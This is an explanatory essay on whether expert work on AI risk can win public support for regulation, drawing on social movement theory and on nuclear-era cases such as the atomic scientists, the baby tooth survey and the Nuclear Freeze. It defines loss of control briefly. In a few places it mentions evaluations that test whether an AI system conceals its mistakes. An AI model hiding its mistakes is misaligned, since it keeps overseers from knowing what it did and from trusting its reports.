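# Expert Knowledge and Public Mobilisation on AI Risk

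## What does it mean for a risk to mobilise the public?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that used to need human judgement, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued publicly about AI's dangers, and a growing number of specialists study them for a living. These specialists estimate how likely various disasters are, test new systems, and advise companies and governments. But politicians in democracies also answer to voters, few of whom read technical reports.

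People disagree about whether experts' work can win broad public support for laws on AI. Some think credible experts are what turns a new danger into a serious political matter. Others think that once a danger becomes the business of paid experts, ordinary people stop treating it as theirs to fight over, and the pressure on politicians fades. People had the same dispute over nuclear power, pollution and the climate long before AI.

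### The risks under discussion

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it or switch it off in time. In the worst case, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A danger of that size is called an existential risk.

Misuse happens when a criminal, a terrorist or a government uses an AI system to break into computer networks, run frauds or get help with a biological weapon. The system itself may work exactly as its makers designed it.

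Worry about jobs covers both unemployment and the quality of the work that remains. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues for more public pressure on AI policy, reports that people in focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable. The worry about children concerns chatbots that young people confide in, befriend or fall in love with. It intensified in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of teenager Adam Raine and the lawsuit that followed.

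Concentrated power is the risk that a few firms, or one government, will own the most capable AI systems and gain wealth and political control that nobody else can check. This could happen even if the systems work as intended. Data centres house the computers that run AI. People who live near them object to the noise and the use of land and water, and many more people fear higher electricity bills. Lost jobs, harm to children and higher electricity bills are proximate harms, which people can already see or expect in their own lives.

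Writers on the subject also speak of a transition to advanced AI, meaning the change from the present economy and government to a society in which AI systems do much of the work that people now do. They disagree about how long it would take and whether it should happen at all. Like the move away from coal, it would benefit some people and harm others, and somebody would have to decide the pace.

### What the experts measure

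A risk assessment is an expert estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the simplest form the assessor multiplies the two. Take an invented chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 500 people in the town next door:

0.001 × 500 = 0.5 expected deaths per year

A quarry where one worker dies every two years, on average, also has a rate of 0.5 deaths per year. The comparison is useful to a safety inspector with a limited budget because it gives her a reason not to spend it all on the danger that gets more news coverage.

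The townspeople may see it differently. The quarry workers took the job, are paid for it and can at least in principle leave, whereas the townspeople may never have agreed to live beside the plant and may get nothing from its profits. The figure of 0.5 is also the same whether the owner, a regulator or a town meeting decided that a 1 in 1,000 chance was acceptable. An assessor can account for some of this, for instance by giving large accidents more weight or by breaking the result down by neighbourhood. But how much more weight to give large accidents is a question of values that further measurement cannot settle. For human extinction, the probability is also a matter of judgement, because there are no past cases to count.

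An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers might give a system fifty practice computer networks and count how many it breaks into, or place it in a staged office and see whether it conceals a mistake. The score is evidence for a risk assessment but is not enough on its own. To estimate the likely harm from a system that can break into networks, an assessor also needs to know who will have access to it, what they want and how good the defences are.

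### From awareness to policy

Mobilisation means people acting together on a political matter, by petition, protest, organisation or vote, rather than only holding an opinion. Most people do rather little of this. Bert Klandermans, a Dutch psychologist who studies protest, reports that in surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6–7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year and 25–26% had signed a petition. Klandermans (2015) writes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. A cause can therefore count as a success even if only a small share of the public takes part.

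Between hearing of a danger and getting a law about it lie several links.

| Link | What it looks like with AI | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | A person has heard that AI may be dangerous | Survey questions on what people have heard |
| Concern | It worries her | Ratings of worry |
| Salience | She weighs it heavily when she judges politicians | Rankings of issues |
| Willingness to act | She says she would sign a petition | Stated intentions |
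| Action | She signs, marches, joins or changes her vote | Counts of signatures, marchers and votes |
| Policy | A legislature passes a law | The law itself |

The order of the steps in the table is a convenience. Laws sometimes pass with little public attention because advocates have lobbied officials, companies and legislators directly. Advocates who use this inside strategy can skip most of the steps.

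Salience needs the most care. It is how high an issue ranks among the matters people care about when they judge politicians. Students of voting brought the word into political science, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the model behind it. In its plain linear form, a voter likes a politician less the larger this sum is:

Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

Here Sⱼ is what the voter wants on issue j, Qⱼ is where the politician stands, and bⱼ is the weight the voter gives the issue. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one issue means less on the others.

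Nobody can observe the weights directly. Pollsters mostly ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien argues that the answers mix up how much an issue matters to someone with how badly she thinks it is going. Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.6 and AI a weight of 0.1, and is content on everything else. The gap between what she wants and what she gets is 2 on the economy and 8 on AI. Multiplying weight by gap gives 1.2 for the economy and 0.8 for AI, so she names the economy. If the economy then recovers until its gap is only 1, its product falls to 0.6 and she names AI, although her view of AI has not changed. A low ranking for AI may mean that people do not care about it, or that they care but another issue is going badly. According to Good Authority, a political science website, some researchers also doubt that the importance people claim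 for an issue predicts their votes very well.

In American gun politics, most people support a measure that few treat as a priority. After the shooting at Sandy Hook school in 2012, about 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate in April 2013. *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues), published by the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2013, argues that the bill failed because voters care more about some issues than others, and only a minority cared intensely about guns. Later polls fit the claim that most voters did not care intensely. In the summer of 2019, Quinnipiac found 93% support for universal checks, while only about 1% named guns as the top problem when Gallup asked.

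Their best evidence is that, in votes between 1993 and 2010, Democratic senators became 15 to 19% more likely to vote pro-gun in the last two years of their terms. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats showed no such change. This pattern fits fear of voters who would punish them over this one issue much better than it fits conviction alone.

In The Hill's *Searching for answers on gun bill*, a pollster disputes the claim that opponents of gun control care more about the issue than supporters do. If 90% favour a policy, he points out, intense opponents can hardly outnumber intense supporters, and when pollsters ask how strongly people hold their view, opponents have no lead. This seems right, but it weakens the claim less than it appears to, because a strong opinion doesn't always decide a vote. A person may favour background checks very strongly and still choose her senator based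 on taxes.

The Senate's rules are a better rival explanation. The bill had majority support but needed 60 of 100 votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the 90 percent lost on gun background checks* counts 54 senators in favour, and PBS's *Polls show voters want increased gun restrictions, so why the political disconnect?* (2016) counts 55. So part of the failure occurred at the last link, where more public concern in states whose senators already supported the bill would not have helped.

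The support was probably also softer than it looked. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 73% wanted the actual bill to pass, noticeably fewer than backed the idea. Four states later put background checks to a direct vote. The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers guns, compared the results with what national polls implied. Washington's measure won 59%, 22 points below expectation, and Nevada's won 50%, 36 points below. The results were similar to each state's party split in the 2016 presidential election. An apathetic majority therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since some of that majority voted no.

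People also drop out between being willing to act and acting. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) divides this step into four conditions: a person must sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, want to go and be able to go. The paper gives no typical rates, but if half of those remaining met each successive condition, about six in every 100 people would take part.

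Many people who would benefit from a campaign also stay at home, reasonably, because they will get the new law anyway if it wins and one more marcher is unlikely to change the result. Klandermans (2002) writes in *How group identification helps to overcome the dilemma of collective action* that injustice alone moves at best a minority of the people it affects. People who do protest tend to feel a sense of injustice, believe that acting together can work, and see themselves as part of a "we" wronged by a "they" who are responsible. The kind of worry matters as well as the amount. In the studies that van Stekelenburg and Klandermans review, anger is associated with protest, while fear is associated with feeling weak and staying away. Most of this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, so taking part may produce some of the confidence and solidarity that seem to cause it.

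The early steps from a risk to public mobilisation look solid for AI, but the later ones are much less certain. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support for regulation in seven countries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people worry about loss of control, but in their own survey AI ranked low among the problems people named.

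### Framing, and what one sentence can do

Framing means presenting an issue so that one cause, victim or remedy stands out. The sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow divide the framing done by social movements into three tasks, which they review in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000).

Diagnostic framing means identifying a problem and who or what is to blame for it. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about the blame. Nuclear disarmament activists in the 1980s all feared the bomb, but they disagreed over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. In another study that Benford and Snow cite, farmers in the Netherlands blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

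Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for getting it. The diagnosis limits which remedies people consider, since someone who blames the arms industry will not start by calling for a moral revival. Allies can still disagree about what to do. Among American opponents of the death penalty, some campaigned for abolition, while others were lawyers who tried to save one client at a time.

Motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Benford found that disarmament activists gave four kinds of reason: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and taking part is the right thing to do. The more the activists stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could change anything, and they compensated by talking about duty. This finding comes from one movement, and Benford and Snow call for more research on when the effect occurs.

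The sentence "AI could cause human extinction" provides only part of a diagnosis. It names a harm but does not explain how the harm would come about, and it names AI as the cause rather than a company, a government or a reckless policy. It also offers no remedy, so a listener who fully believes it could demand a ban, a treaty, more research funding or nothing at all. As motivation, it conveys the greatest possible severity, but not when extinction might happen or whether the listener's own effort would make a difference. The "we" under threat includes everyone on earth, which leaves no "they" to oppose.

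Adding a probability, as in "a 5% chance of extinction", makes the severity more exact but adds nothing about blame or remedy. The missing parts are similar to those left out of the calculation for the chemical plant: who bears the harm, who agreed to it and who decides. A campaigner might supply them by saying that a handful of companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking, that Congress should require a licence before they build anything more powerful, and that calling your senator before next month's vote could change the result. That message includes a culprit, an injustice, a remedy, a deadline and an action people can take.

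The longer version loses some supporters, which may explain why experts so often prefer the short one. People with very different politics can sign a sentence that contains no blame or demands. Each addition gives some of them a reason to drop out, much as fewer Americans backed the background checks bill than backed background checks. For example, a computer scientist may accept the danger but think licensing is useless, while a trade unionist who would gladly march for licensing may not believe in the extinction risk.

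## Why might professional expertise lose political force?

A cause becomes professional when paid specialists, with their own methods and institutions, take over most of the work. Some writers think this weakens the cause's influence over politicians. They give at least six reasons, not all of them consistent with each other. Others reply that many causes would have made no progress without paid specialists.

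### Choices presented as calculations

In a 1963 article on the "scientisation of politics", the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three possible relationships between experts and politicians. Politicians can choose the goals and leave experts to find the means. Experts can work out what the situation supposedly requires and leave politicians only to carry it out. Or the two can keep questioning each other in public, since what people want depends partly on what is possible, and what researchers study depends partly on what people want. Habermas favoured public questioning and feared government by experts.

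The invented chemical plant described earlier has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly leak. A town council might refuse anything worse than 1 in 10,000 and tell the engineers to achieve it. But if the engineers announce that 1 in 1,000 is acceptable because similar plants run at that level, they have made the choice for the council, and a resident who objects seems to misunderstand the statistics. Treating a choice about values or power as a technical question for experts is called depoliticisation. If Habermas is right, we should expect arguments to shift from whether to accept a danger to how to measure it, and people without training to stop taking part.

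*Habermas Models of Decisionism* uses Habermas's three models to compare alcohol prevention policy across the Swiss cantons. The best results overall came where administrators were in charge and kept close ties to scientists, so expert influence need not make policy worse. But the study judges policies by their design and output, while Habermas worried about whether the public still had a part in making them.

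Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, doubts that frightening predictions offer a way out of such dry politics. In his 2010 article "Apocalypse Forever?" he argues that images of climate catastrophe present all of humanity as the victim and carbon dioxide as the enemy. The obvious remedy is then to manage the gas through carbon markets and emissions targets and leave the economy as it is. Like the bare sentence about AI and extinction, this story treats everyone as one group and names no human opponents. Cassegard (2015), in *Towards post apocalyptic*, agrees that talk of apocalypse has become normal in respectable speech, but points to other writers who see it differently.

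According to ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025), which reports a lecture Swyngedouw gave at a summer school on populism, he now says that radical accounts of the climate also rely on simple oppositions and distract from capitalism. This makes his theory hard to test by counting marchers, because even a march of a million people could count as depoliticised. But the theory does predict that campaigns built on expert warnings will ask for targets and new technology more often than for changes in ownership or control.

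The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. If people won't accept an official's judgement, she can at least show that she followed a formula. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Rival agencies, railways and electricity companies kept attacking its projects, and the Corps responded with ever stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, who had elite training and a secure position, also calculated a great deal but kept more room for judgement.

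If Porter is right, formal numbers will spread through an agency after courts, legislators or rivals attack it. The US Environmental Protection Agency seems to fit this pattern, since it adopted formal risk assessment while companies were challenging its rules in court. The effect on the public is less clear. A fixed formula can protect people from officials who favour their friends. But it also contains some value judgements that the public doesn't see, such as how much a flooded valley is worth, and anyone who wants to challenge them may need to hire an economist.

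### Members, staff and disruption

The political scientist Theda Skocpol argues in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) that Americans moved from joining associations to paying professionals to speak for them. The large associations of the 1950s, such as the American Legion for war veterans, had local chapters that held meetings and elected officers. In *Voice and Inequality*, Skocpol estimates that 3–5% of American adults held a leadership role in the twenty largest associations in 1955. A factory worker could learn in these associations how to run a meeting, keep accounts and deal with people of a different class. Until 1960, at least four in five Massachusetts state senators listed such memberships. After 1965, they began to list advocacy groups and the boards of charities instead.

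Between 1960 and 1990 the number of national associations rose from about 6,000 to about 23,000, but many of the new ones had no members, or had supporters who only sent cheques. Skocpol gives several causes. Most of the old associations excluded Black Americans and separated men from women, which put off younger people. Foundations offered grants, and computerised mailing lists let groups raise money without holding meetings. A 1969 law also required federal agencies to write environmental impact statements, and environmental groups hired policy experts to influence them. The law gave these groups a say that mostly specialists could use.

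A Washington Monthly review of the book points out that the new professional groups had great successes, particularly in civil rights. Skocpol accepts that much of the change was good, but she complains that although more causes now have a spokesperson, fewer ordinary people have any influence over what the spokesperson says.

Her best-known comparison is in *Associations Without Members*, a 1999 article in The American Prospect. During the Second World War, university presidents and many liberals wanted a cheap and complicated scheme for returning soldiers. The American Legion instead drafted a bill that offered every veteran up to four years of education, along with loans and mortgages. Thousands of its local posts lobbied for the bill, and even conservatives in Congress voted for it in 1944. Fifty years later, President Clinton's plan for national health insurance had no comparable organisation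 behind it, and business and professional groups blocked it. The comparison shows what a large membership can do, but it probably makes her theory look stronger than it is. Returning soldiers are easy to support, whereas many of the people Clinton asked for support already had insurance and could worry about losing it.

Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, used a directory of American associations to test part of the argument. They found that groups without members did not become a larger share of the total, which should have happened if staff were replacing members. Groups with members made up between 59% and 69% of public affairs organisations from 1968 to 1998, and the share without members was highest in 1968, before most of the change that Skocpol describes. The share of membership groups with chapters rose from about 21% in 1974 to over 40%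 in 1998.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of her claim, but it is a count of organisations, not people. In 1955 the General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs. At its peak in 1993 the National Organization for Women had about 280,000 members in 800 chapters. Each counts as one organisation. Walker and colleagues themselves think membership probably no longer means quite what it did.

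Skocpol also names groups, including the National Rifle Association (NRA) and the anti-abortion National Right to Life Committee, that kept or built chapters while others hired lobbyists. Both are conservative, and the NRA represents the gun owners whose votes senators seem to have feared. Her theory predicts that a cause with chapters will beat one with a mailing list when the two have about equal public support.

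In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied the unemployed and industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare recipients' movement of the 1960s. They argue that poor people have little to bargain with except their cooperation, which they can withdraw by striking, rioting or refusing to pay rent. In their account, governments make concessions while the disruption lasts, and organisers spend that time signing up members and building permanent organisations. Politicians welcome these organisations because they take people off the streets, but lose interest in them once things are quiet again. The largest gains should therefore come at the height of disruption, with few after the organisations are established.

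Piven and Cloward object to formal organisation even when it is made up of ordinary members, so their advice to a new movement would be nearly the opposite of Skocpol's. The civil rights movement seems the hardest of Piven and Cloward's four cases to reconcile with their view, because Black churches had organised many of the protesters long before the protests began.

### Issues that few people follow

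The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) when companies get the laws they want. He studied France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, looking at the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one firm buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from opposing managers, and both politicians and journalists relied on managers to explain how takeovers worked. Managers have a harder time getting their way on executive pay, which angers people and makes headlines.

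Culpepper predicts that business will do well when an issue is technical and gets little press coverage, and worse once coverage rises. On this account, anyone who tries to influence AI law quietly, for instance from a government testing institute, is working where company lobbyists are strongest. Newspapers may also ignore a subject because nobody powerful is fighting business over it, so the causation might run partly the other way.

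### What money and staff make possible

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald ask why there were far more social movements in the 1960s when they could find little sign of the unprecedented political participation that observers at the time thought they saw. In a 1955 national survey, 64% of adults belonged to no association, and in 1962 more than half still belonged to none. Voting rates in the 1960s were within a few points of those in the 1950s.

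McCarthy and Zald argue that grievances are common but the means to act on them are scarce. Foundations, churches and government had begun to pay for activism, and people could now make a career of it. Like Skocpol decades later, they describe paid staff taking over what members used to do, but they see this as a way for people to express discontent. They call their argument largely inferential and speculative, and say that understanding a movement also requires studying the grievance. They also suggest that rising incomes should have reduced grievances, which is weak reasoning for a decade whose protests were largely about war and racial equality.

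Their theory predicts that movements will grow when they gain money and staff, even if people's grievances have not grown. The directory study gives this some support. Among peace and human rights groups, Walker and colleagues found that years with more organisations without members were followed by years in which more membership organisations were founded, after controlling for news coverage, government attention and available funding. A staff-only group can supply lawyers, research or training that a new local group could not afford.

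The American abortion-rights movement shows the strengths and weaknesses of professionally run organisations. *The Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1995) traces how a small group of activists, helped by the momentum of other 1960s movements, won legal abortion in 1973. Staggenborg (1988) found that unpaid leaders and informal groups started the movement and invented most of its new tactics. Professional managers came later and gave their organisations formal rules and a division of labour, which helped the organisations survive when public interest fell and made it easier for them to work in coalitions.

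After 1973 the US abortion-rights movement needed both professionals and local activists. According to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, the national group NARAL became more professional, which helped it survive, lobby and bring lawsuits, while local activists protected clinics and escorted women past opponents. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) also links professionalisation to survival, but to less innovation as well. The movement survived, but the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. Skocpol could point out that the movement's opponents had a federation with chapters. But the outcome also depended on which presidents had the chance to appoint judges, and one case can't show how much each factor mattered.

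Kleidman (1994), who studied three peace campaigns, finds earlier research divided on how professionals affect volunteers. The claim that they discourage or erode volunteering is only one of three patterns in that literature. A single answer is unlikely, because a paid organiser might recruit volunteers or write a report that makes them unnecessary.

Peter Haas goes further and describes experts who needed no movement to influence policy. He calls a network of specialists an epistemic community if they share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy goals. In his main case, the countries around the Mediterranean agreed in the 1970s to control pollution, even though several were hostile to one another. Leaders did not know how bad the pollution was or what it would cost them, so they asked marine scientists and ecologists. Some of these specialists then took government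 posts, and Haas found that the countries where they did, including Algeria and Egypt, came to support stronger controls.

Haas's theory predicts that policy will follow once experts enter ministries, whether or not the public is paying attention. This requires that the experts agree with one another and that leaders are unsure of their own interests. Culpepper also describes politics without public mobilisation, but in his account managers win rather than scientists. The outcome may depend on whether a well-organised industry has much to lose and has its own experts.

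### Dangers that nobody can see

In *Risk Society* (published in German in 1986), the sociologist Ulrich Beck argues that many modern dangers are invisible without science. People can feel hunger, but they can't taste radiation in milk, so someone has to measure it and determine what dose is harmful. Scientists and engineers also helped create many of these dangers and often declare them safe. A movement against them therefore has to dispute some experts' claims while relying on other experts for evidence.

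If Beck is right, some professionalisation is unavoidable, and movements should grow when scientists publish alarming findings or change sides. How much a movement needs experts depends on the risk. A translator knows when she has lost her work to a machine, but people may need an evaluation to discover that an AI system hides its mistakes.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, studied a case in which people had to rely on experts in this way. In May 1986, days after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Officials first said there was no cause for concern, but in June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks, expecting the contamination to fall quickly. They soon extended the ban indefinitely, and on some farms restrictions lasted until 2012. Their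 forecast was based on clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept absorbing caesium, which the sheep then ate.

Wynne's interviews with the farmers show that experts made other mistakes on matters the farmers knew well. Advisers suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said hill sheep would not touch. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the scientists later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. Many farmers also suspected that caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it had come from Chernobyl, but later measurements traced about half of it to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

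Wynne concludes that the farmers judged the experts by their behaviour and were not simply ignorant of science. They saw people who were too sure of themselves and did not consult them. This is convincing, though it comes from interviews in one district, and the farmers would not have known about the caesium without the experts' instruments. Losing trust in the experts did not lead the farmers to form a movement. They depended on officials for compensation, and some had friends or relatives who worked at Sellafield.

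### Where the two cases disagree

- Habermas and Skocpol expect ordinary people to take a smaller part as specialists take over an issue. McCarthy and Zald expect movements to grow as money and staff arrive.
- According to Piven and Cloward, governments concede most during disruption and little afterwards. Staggenborg's work suggests that formal organisations can keep winning, or at least defending, things after the excitement is over.
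- When few people follow an issue, Culpepper expects business to get its way. Haas expects a united group of experts to get theirs.
- Swyngedouw thinks expert warnings of catastrophe produce agreement without an opponent or a demand for deep change. On Beck's view, expert findings can start a movement by making a hidden danger public.
- If good measurements are enough to earn trust, the most accurate experts should be the most persuasive. Wynne's farmers suggest that people also judge whether experts admit uncertainty and listen.

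## How did warnings about nuclear weapons and nuclear power reach the public?

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons in secret understood the danger before almost anyone else. Over the next forty years, American experts warned the public about the bomb, the fallout from testing it and the reactors that used the same physics. Some warnings led to changes in the law or large street protests, while others led to neither, and the quality of the science explains only a small part of the difference.

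### The atomic scientists

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, thought the bill threatened their whole field. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the project's four main sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman dropped his support by the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill for civilian control, which became law in 1946 with somewhat tighter secrecy rules.

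Most of the campaigners were young working scientists. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government, such as Robert Oppenheimer, stayed out of the movement (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). The scientists' federation had only about 3,000 members at its height (*Nuclear Protest Movements*), but it found much larger allies. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists among these allies the Farm Bureau, a large union federation and the General Federation of Women's Clubs, one of the chapter-based associations whose decline Skocpol regrets.

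The scientists also called for international control of atomic weapons, arguing that other countries would soon learn to build the bomb and that no defence against it existed. In a 1946 national survey that Eberhart (2020) describes, 98% of Americans knew about the bomb. But when Gallup asked in October 1945 what the most important problem of the coming year would be, 42% named jobs and 2% named controlling the bomb. In another poll that month, only 17% wanted the United Nations Security Council to control bomb-making.

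The scientists asked the advertising industry for help, and from late summer 1946 announcers on popular radio shows read out their messages. One told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups. Another compared public ignorance to a keg of dynamite that listeners were sitting on. The scientists disagreed about what Americans should do, and they couldn't raise the money for a pamphlet to explain more. Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans About Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the campaign failed largely because it frightened people without giving them a clear action to take.

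This criticism of the advertisements is convincing. Melillo also suggests that a better campaign might have pushed Truman to negotiate further with the Soviet Union and helped prevent the arms race. That is much harder to believe, because any agreement needed Soviet consent and American radio listeners had no influence over Stalin.

The movement then came under attack. From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections had trouble getting security clearances, and a congressional committee pursued the physicist Edward Condon for years. Drueding found internal memos telling members to separate their political opinions carefully from scientific facts. By 1950, lack of money and political trouble had nearly shut the movement down. The officials Porter described turned to formulas when outsiders distrusted them, and these scientists seem to have turned to neutral facts for a similar reason. Their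 retreat from politics came at least partly from fear, so professional careers can't fully explain it.

### Baby teeth

Open-air nuclear weapons tests release radioactive dust, which spreads on the wind and comes down with rain and snow. The dust contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public from the Committee for Nuclear Information, explains how strontium-90 travels from soil to grass to cows' milk, and then into children's bones and teeth. Scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, founded the committee in April 1958. That December it began asking parents for the teeth their children had lost.

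Volunteers took collection forms for children's teeth to every school in the city and county, and to libraries and drugstores. Dentists, churches and scout troops helped. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by its end in 1970. Parents who posted teeth gave the scientists material they needed, and the scientists were measuring children from the parents' own city.

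The public had to take other warnings about fallout more on trust. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that the tests up to 1958 would eventually produce about a million seriously defective children and two million deaths before or soon after birth. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, replied in Life magazine that radiation from tests "may conceivably be helpful". History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021) recounts both claims. Few readers could judge which of the two famous scientists was right. The teeth showed exposure but not how many children would fall ill, so they couldn't settle the argument, though they made it very hard to deny that fallout had reached St Louis.

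In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims that the baby tooth survey persuaded President Kennedy to sign the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say only that the survey played a role in ratification, which is easier to defend. Eric Reiss, whose wife Louise directed the survey, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. Their son remembers Kennedy telephoning the family home in the spring of 1962, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand long-term radiation effects*.

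The survey's most famous result, however, came too late to influence the treaty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that strontium-90 levels were fifty times higher in the baby teeth of children born in 1963 than in those of children born in 1950. Children usually start losing their baby teeth at about six, so the 1963 group's teeth would not have been available until about 1969, and the senators must have seen earlier figures. Kennedy also had other reasons to sign, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war.

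The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* reports that Reiss was proud of succeeding through science and not politics. That account fits the laboratory work better than the rest of the project, which recruited schoolchildren across a city and sent a witness to the Senate. The treaty solved the part of the problem that parents could see, and strontium-90 in the teeth fell by half within four years, but both powers kept testing underground and building weapons.

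### A demand that fitted in one sentence

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had studied arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union "adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", along with the missiles and new aircraft that carried them. She told Time magazine, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be simple, effective and bilateral to involve people. Peace groups had already been asking the United States to stop building weapons unilaterally. By including the Soviet Union, Forsberg removed the objection that America would fall behind.

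The Nuclear Freeze proposal attracted little notice at first. Then activists in western Massachusetts put it on the November 1980 ballot, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. One organiser recalls in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that the ballot question was a "marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave activists a reason to hold house meetings and rallies. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the Freeze. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* also counts 25 national unions and nearly all the large religious bodies among the Freeze's supporters.

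On 12 June 1982, demonstrators marched through New York to Central Park. Wittner puts their number at nearly a million, and *Calling to Halt* at about three-quarters of a million. On either figure, it was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, the Freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. According to Nukewatch, a campaign group, about 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour. National polls at the time found about 72% support. Support was therefore lower at the ballot box than in the polls, as it was for background checks in Nevada, but the gap was much smaller.

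Congress responded to the Freeze movement. In December 1982 it held up money for making the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement for the delay. In the spring of 1983 the House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution. Wittner says the Republican Senate defeated a similar one, while The Nation's *Remembering June 12* says watered-down versions passed both chambers. Either way, President Reagan never negotiated a freeze.

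The nuclear Freeze movement faded partly because voters could approve a freeze in their own state, but only the president could negotiate one. In 1984 they re-elected Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had also run a group drawn from several departments and sent officials around the country to argue against the Freeze. Reagan claimed, without producing evidence, that foreign agents had helped start the campaign.

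In March 1983 Reagan also offered the public a different remedy, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. It addressed the same fear as the Freeze without stopping any weapons programme, and *The SDI* describes it as a further challenge to the movement. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists (1982) had thought the administration could not take over the Freeze, because any official counter-proposal would look like less than a full halt. Press coverage of the Freeze fell sharply after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group, and the combined organisation survived but no longer drew large crowds.

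### Did the Freeze change Reagan's policy?

Wittner believes that the Freeze campaign influenced Reagan, and he has good evidence that it worried the White House. A month after two senators announced a Freeze resolution in March 1982, Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This remark is probably the most useful evidence because Reagan himself connected eliminating the weapons to political pressure.

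The Freeze movement clearly changed what Reagan said and probably made him keener to negotiate, but the case that it produced the treaties is much weaker. They came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in March 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Gorbachev met Western peace activists often, followed some of their advice and publicly acknowledged their influence. That may be true, but a Soviet leader also had diplomatic reasons to praise them. Reagan's admirers credit the treaties to his military build-up, and others to his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons.

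Another possible influence on Reagan was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the misery that follows, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Reagan watched it about a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film helped change his course. But he saw it in the same season as the protests and his conversation with Shultz, so the timing doesn't show how much each influenced him.

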